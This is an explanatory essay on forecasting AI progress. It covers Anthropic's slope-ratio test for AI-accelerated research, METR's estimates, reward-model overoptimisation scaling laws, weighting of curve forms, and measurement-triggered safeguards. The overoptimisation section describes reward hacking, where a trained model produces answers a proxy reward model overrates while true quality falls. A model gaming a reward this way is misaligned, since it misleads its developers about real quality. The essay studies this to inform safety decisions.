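Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a test for this acceleration based on a piecewise fit. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one score per model, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). It then fits one straight line to its leading models' scores before a chosen break and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

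Anthropic ran the test with the break at each of the three models before the latest release. The ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope of the index increased from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released only about two months before Mythos Preview, it increased from 15.7 to 67.4.

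A spread like that is what a single jump would produce. Suppose progress continues at s points a year, and one model lands J points above the line. If the later line runs from the old trend at the break to that model, and the break is τ years before it, then

slope ratio = 1 + J/(s·τ)

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year. With those numbers, the slope after the break is about 3.6 times the slope before it if the break came two months before Mythos Preview, and 2.2 times if it came four and a half months before. These ratios are not far from what Anthropic found. If the slope had really changed, the ratio should depend much less on which break the analyst picks after the change. But with only one model above the old line, a jump and a steeper slope fit equally well. Anthropic said it did not know whether the new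 trend would continue.

Anthropic decided that the threshold had not been crossed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the curve. Staff who had worked on the advances said that AI had given them little help. Surveyed employees estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, since research also needs compute. The slope also reflects help from earlier models, not what Mythos Preview would contribute. Anthropic therefore treats the test as a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration, which would show up as a bend in the curve. If a bend does appear, other evidence is needed to explain it.

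Evidence in the next system cards supported a one-time jump over compounding acceleration. In June, Anthropic reasoned that compounding acceleration should have put Claude Mythos 5 further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview, but the two models were about equally far above it. In September, Anthropic wrote in the Claude Mythos 5.1 card that the earlier gain looked like a one-time event that had shifted the whole line upward.

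The point estimates support this, but not strongly. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5. Three months of progress would add 3.4 points at the old rate and 6.8 at twice that rate. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 alone is almost 11 points wide, though some of that error is probably shared between the two models and would cancel in a comparison. Refitting the index for the September card also lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points.

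METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a slope ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Applying the policy also requires estimating how much of the speed-up comes from AI, which METR guesses is about 80%. If 80% of the extra 0.9 is due to AI, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7, just under the threshold. At the top of the interval, that factor would be 2.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

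There are other explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the slope for OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models had no such break until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later, in which case the doubling would happen once at each company instead of causing further acceleration. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on trend on the public version of the index.

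With this much uncertainty, people who looked at similar evidence reached different decisions. Anthropic's public August report said AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. It also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) when Anthropic again did not treat the threshold as crossed in November. A yes-or-no rule at exactly 2 makes the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 look important, although no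 available measurement can distinguish them.

### How far to optimise a learned reward

Developers often train a model to score well on a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgements. Early in training, the answers improve as the score rises. With enough optimisation, the model produces answers that the reward model overrates, and real quality falls. Developers have to decide when to stop, usually without seeing the whole curve of quality against optimisation.

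In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. They then optimised answers against a proxy and recorded the gold score. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's.

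"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests two methods of optimizing against a proxy reward model. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, which gives d² = ln n - (n - 1)/n, where d² is the KL divergence between the optimized and initial policies. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Setting the derivative of each method's fitted reward curve to zero gives the value of d at which that curve peaks.

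| Method | True reward gained | Peak | Back to the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α - βd) | d = α/(2β) | d = α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α - β log d) | d = e^(α/β - 1) | d = e^(α/β) |

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy, and larger proxies generally allow more optimisation before the peak.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n equation using values of n up to 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 in advance, and the prediction held. Although this extended n by a factor of 60, d only rose from 2.4 to 3.2, because it grows slowly with n. They made no such advance prediction for the reinforcement learning equation, which they acknowledge can't be right for very small amounts of optimisation because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

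A made-up example shows why it helps to measure up to n = 60,000 instead of stopping at n = 1,000. Suppose the true curve for best-of-n is d(1 - 0.15d). The other form, with α = 0.85 and β = 0.242, stays within about 3% of it from n = 6 to n = 1,000. At n = 60,000 it is 9% higher, which careful measurement could detect. The true curve peaks at d = 3.3 and the other at about 12. A developer who stopped measuring at n = 1,000 could have believed either curve. If they chose the wrong one and optimized to its peak, the true reward would fall far below where it started.

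Later work supports the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Quality often began to fall before the model had gone through the training data once. The reinforcement learning equation fit the results reasonably well, but this is mainly evidence that it fits within the observed range.

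Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that combining several reward models almost eliminated the decline for best-of-n, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. The location of the peak therefore depends on the training setup, and a curve fitted to one setup may lead to bad decisions about another.

### Reporting and weighting the forms

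In all three cases, the most useful first step is to publish the forecast under every form that testing has not ruled out. A single median can hide the disagreement between forms. If half the weight is on a curve that gives 2028 and half on one that gives 2049, the median may fall in the late 2030s, which neither curve supports. A prediction envelope like Mlodozeniec and Frei's shows the range within one form, so a forecaster needs a separate envelope for each. The forecaster should leave out forms that have failed, such as the logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025.

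Many decisions also require a weight for each form. By Bayes' rule, a form's weight after seeing the data is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the data under that form. When two forms fit almost equally well, the data barely change their relative weights. For example, two forms that start at 50% each and differ by 0.5 in natural log-probability end at 62% and 38%. The final weights then depend mostly on the prior weights, and forecasters should explain how they chose them.

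The weight given to each curve can come from its record on similar problems, such as the average errors of M1 to M4 and the broken power law, though those errors come from forecasts at only twice the fitted scale. It can also come from a tested mechanism, such as the spread of success rates that explains the repeated-attempts power law. In Lee and colleagues' Bayesian extrapolation, the weights come from the mix of artificial curves used in training, which is at least explicit. Most of the weight on faster-than-exponential AI progress comes from expert judgement, which is usable, but readers should know that it isn't a result of the fit.

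### Choosing the next experiment

Collecting more data where the curves agree mostly narrows the estimates of their constants. An experiment is more useful where the curves differ by much more than the measurement error, provided it doesn't take too much time or too many resources. In the reward example, rating answers at n = 60,000 gives more information about the peak than rating many more answers at n = 1,000.

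Waiting for future models to show which time-horizon curve is right would be slow, because the curves barely separate in the first year. It may be quicker to test part of the argument for the faster curve, which is that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The faster curve would gain support if Nguyen and Fithian's method showed difficulty flattening out on tasks of several weeks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. However, reliable timings for such long tasks are hard to get.

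Forecasters should also register their predictions before the results arrive. A useful entry includes the functional form, the last data point used, how the forecaster will choose any break, and which result would make them drop the form. In the June card, Anthropic explained how compounding acceleration should have changed Mythos 5's score. It would have been a much stronger test if Anthropic had made that prediction in the April card, with a number. Registration matters most for piecewise fits, because an analyst who picks the break after seeing the data can get almost any slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3.

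### Safeguards tied to measurements

A safeguard that starts on a forecast date inherits all the doubt about the curve. One that starts when a measured ability reaches a set level inherits much less, because the curve then only has to cover the time needed to prepare. The trigger level is

trigger = dangerous level / (growth during preparation × measurement error)

Suppose month-long tasks (167 hours) are the dangerous level, the safeguard takes six months to build, and measurements can be off by a factor of two. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 to 2.9 in six months on all four curves in the table above. The trigger for starting work on the safeguard is then about 29 hours whichever curve is right, even though the same four curves differ by a factor of 14 over two years.

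This margin does not cover a sharp break. If the doubling time suddenly fell to two months, the horizon would grow eightfold in those six months, and the trigger would need to be about 10 hours. The margin also would not cover a jump like Mythos Preview's, which equaled about five months of progress on Anthropic's index in one release. A developer has to decide how large a surprise the margin should cover, and past breaks are a better guide to that than the current fit.

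The test also has to be reliable at the trigger level. METR's older task suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not have supported a trigger at 29 hours. Anthropic's automated research tasks had the same problem by April 2026, when Mythos Preview exceeded the best human results on them and a high score no longer showed how close the model was to the threshold. Developers can also check forecasts of harms that appear only after many queries by releasing a model to a small group first and comparing the observed rate with the forecast before releasing it more widely.

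### When a small chance is enough to act

Suppose a company can build a safeguard now or wait. If the slow curve is right, building now is an unnecessary loss of 1 unit. If the fast curve is right, waiting means building too late, a loss of 10 units. The company gives the fast curve a probability of p.

- Expected cost of acting now: (1 - p)·1
- Expected cost of waiting: p·10

If p is the probability that early action is needed, and acting too late is 10 times as bad as acting early without need, then acting now is better when 10p is greater than 1 - p. This happens when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If acting too late is R times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + R), which is 25% when R is 3 and 1% when R is 99. The company should therefore often prepare for a curve that it thinks is probably wrong.

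A third option is to run a test first. At p = 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 for acting now and 2 for waiting. Suppose running a test adds a loss of 0.3 and the test identifies the right curve 90% of the time. Following its result adds an expected loss of 0.2 for missing the fast curve and 0.08 for false alarms, for a total of 0.58. Testing is the best option, but only if the result arrives in time to act. In the time-horizon example, a two-year test would finish too late.

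### Subjective weights and worst cases

The company doesn't need a precise probability to use this calculation. At a cost ratio of 10, someone who gives the fast curve 45% and someone who gives it 15% should do the same thing, because both estimates are above the 9% threshold. They need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of it. The calculation is therefore useful despite the objection, similar to titotal's complaint about timelines models, that the probabilities are subjective and it only makes a guess look precise. Declining to give a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because waiting makes sense only if the chance is below the threshold. The cost ratio is often just as uncertain as the probability, and people should argue about it more than they do.

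Others worry that planning for the worst curve can justify anything. This is a fair criticism of rules that ignore probability. One such rule, minimax regret, means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an outcome is than the best choice would have achieved. Here the worst regret is 1 for acting and 10 for waiting, so the rule favors acting even if the fast curve has one chance in a million. At those odds, the expected-cost rule would favor acting only if late action cost more than 999,999 times as much as unnecessary early action.

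It also helps to require that a curve has passed tests that could have ruled it out, since anyone can draw a steeper one. The decision should also take into account the downsides of acting, including delayed benefits and attention taken from other risks. A broad halt to development should require a much higher probability that the curve is right than starting security work six months early, because an unnecessary halt would do much more harm.

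These replies work less well when the possible loss is extreme. If the late outcome is a permanent catastrophe, the ratio could be so large that a probability of one in a million seems to justify almost any measure. No data can distinguish that probability from one in a billion. Expected loss alone doesn't settle such cases. A practical compromise is to take small, reversible steps even at low probabilities, and to decide in advance which measurements would justify larger ones.
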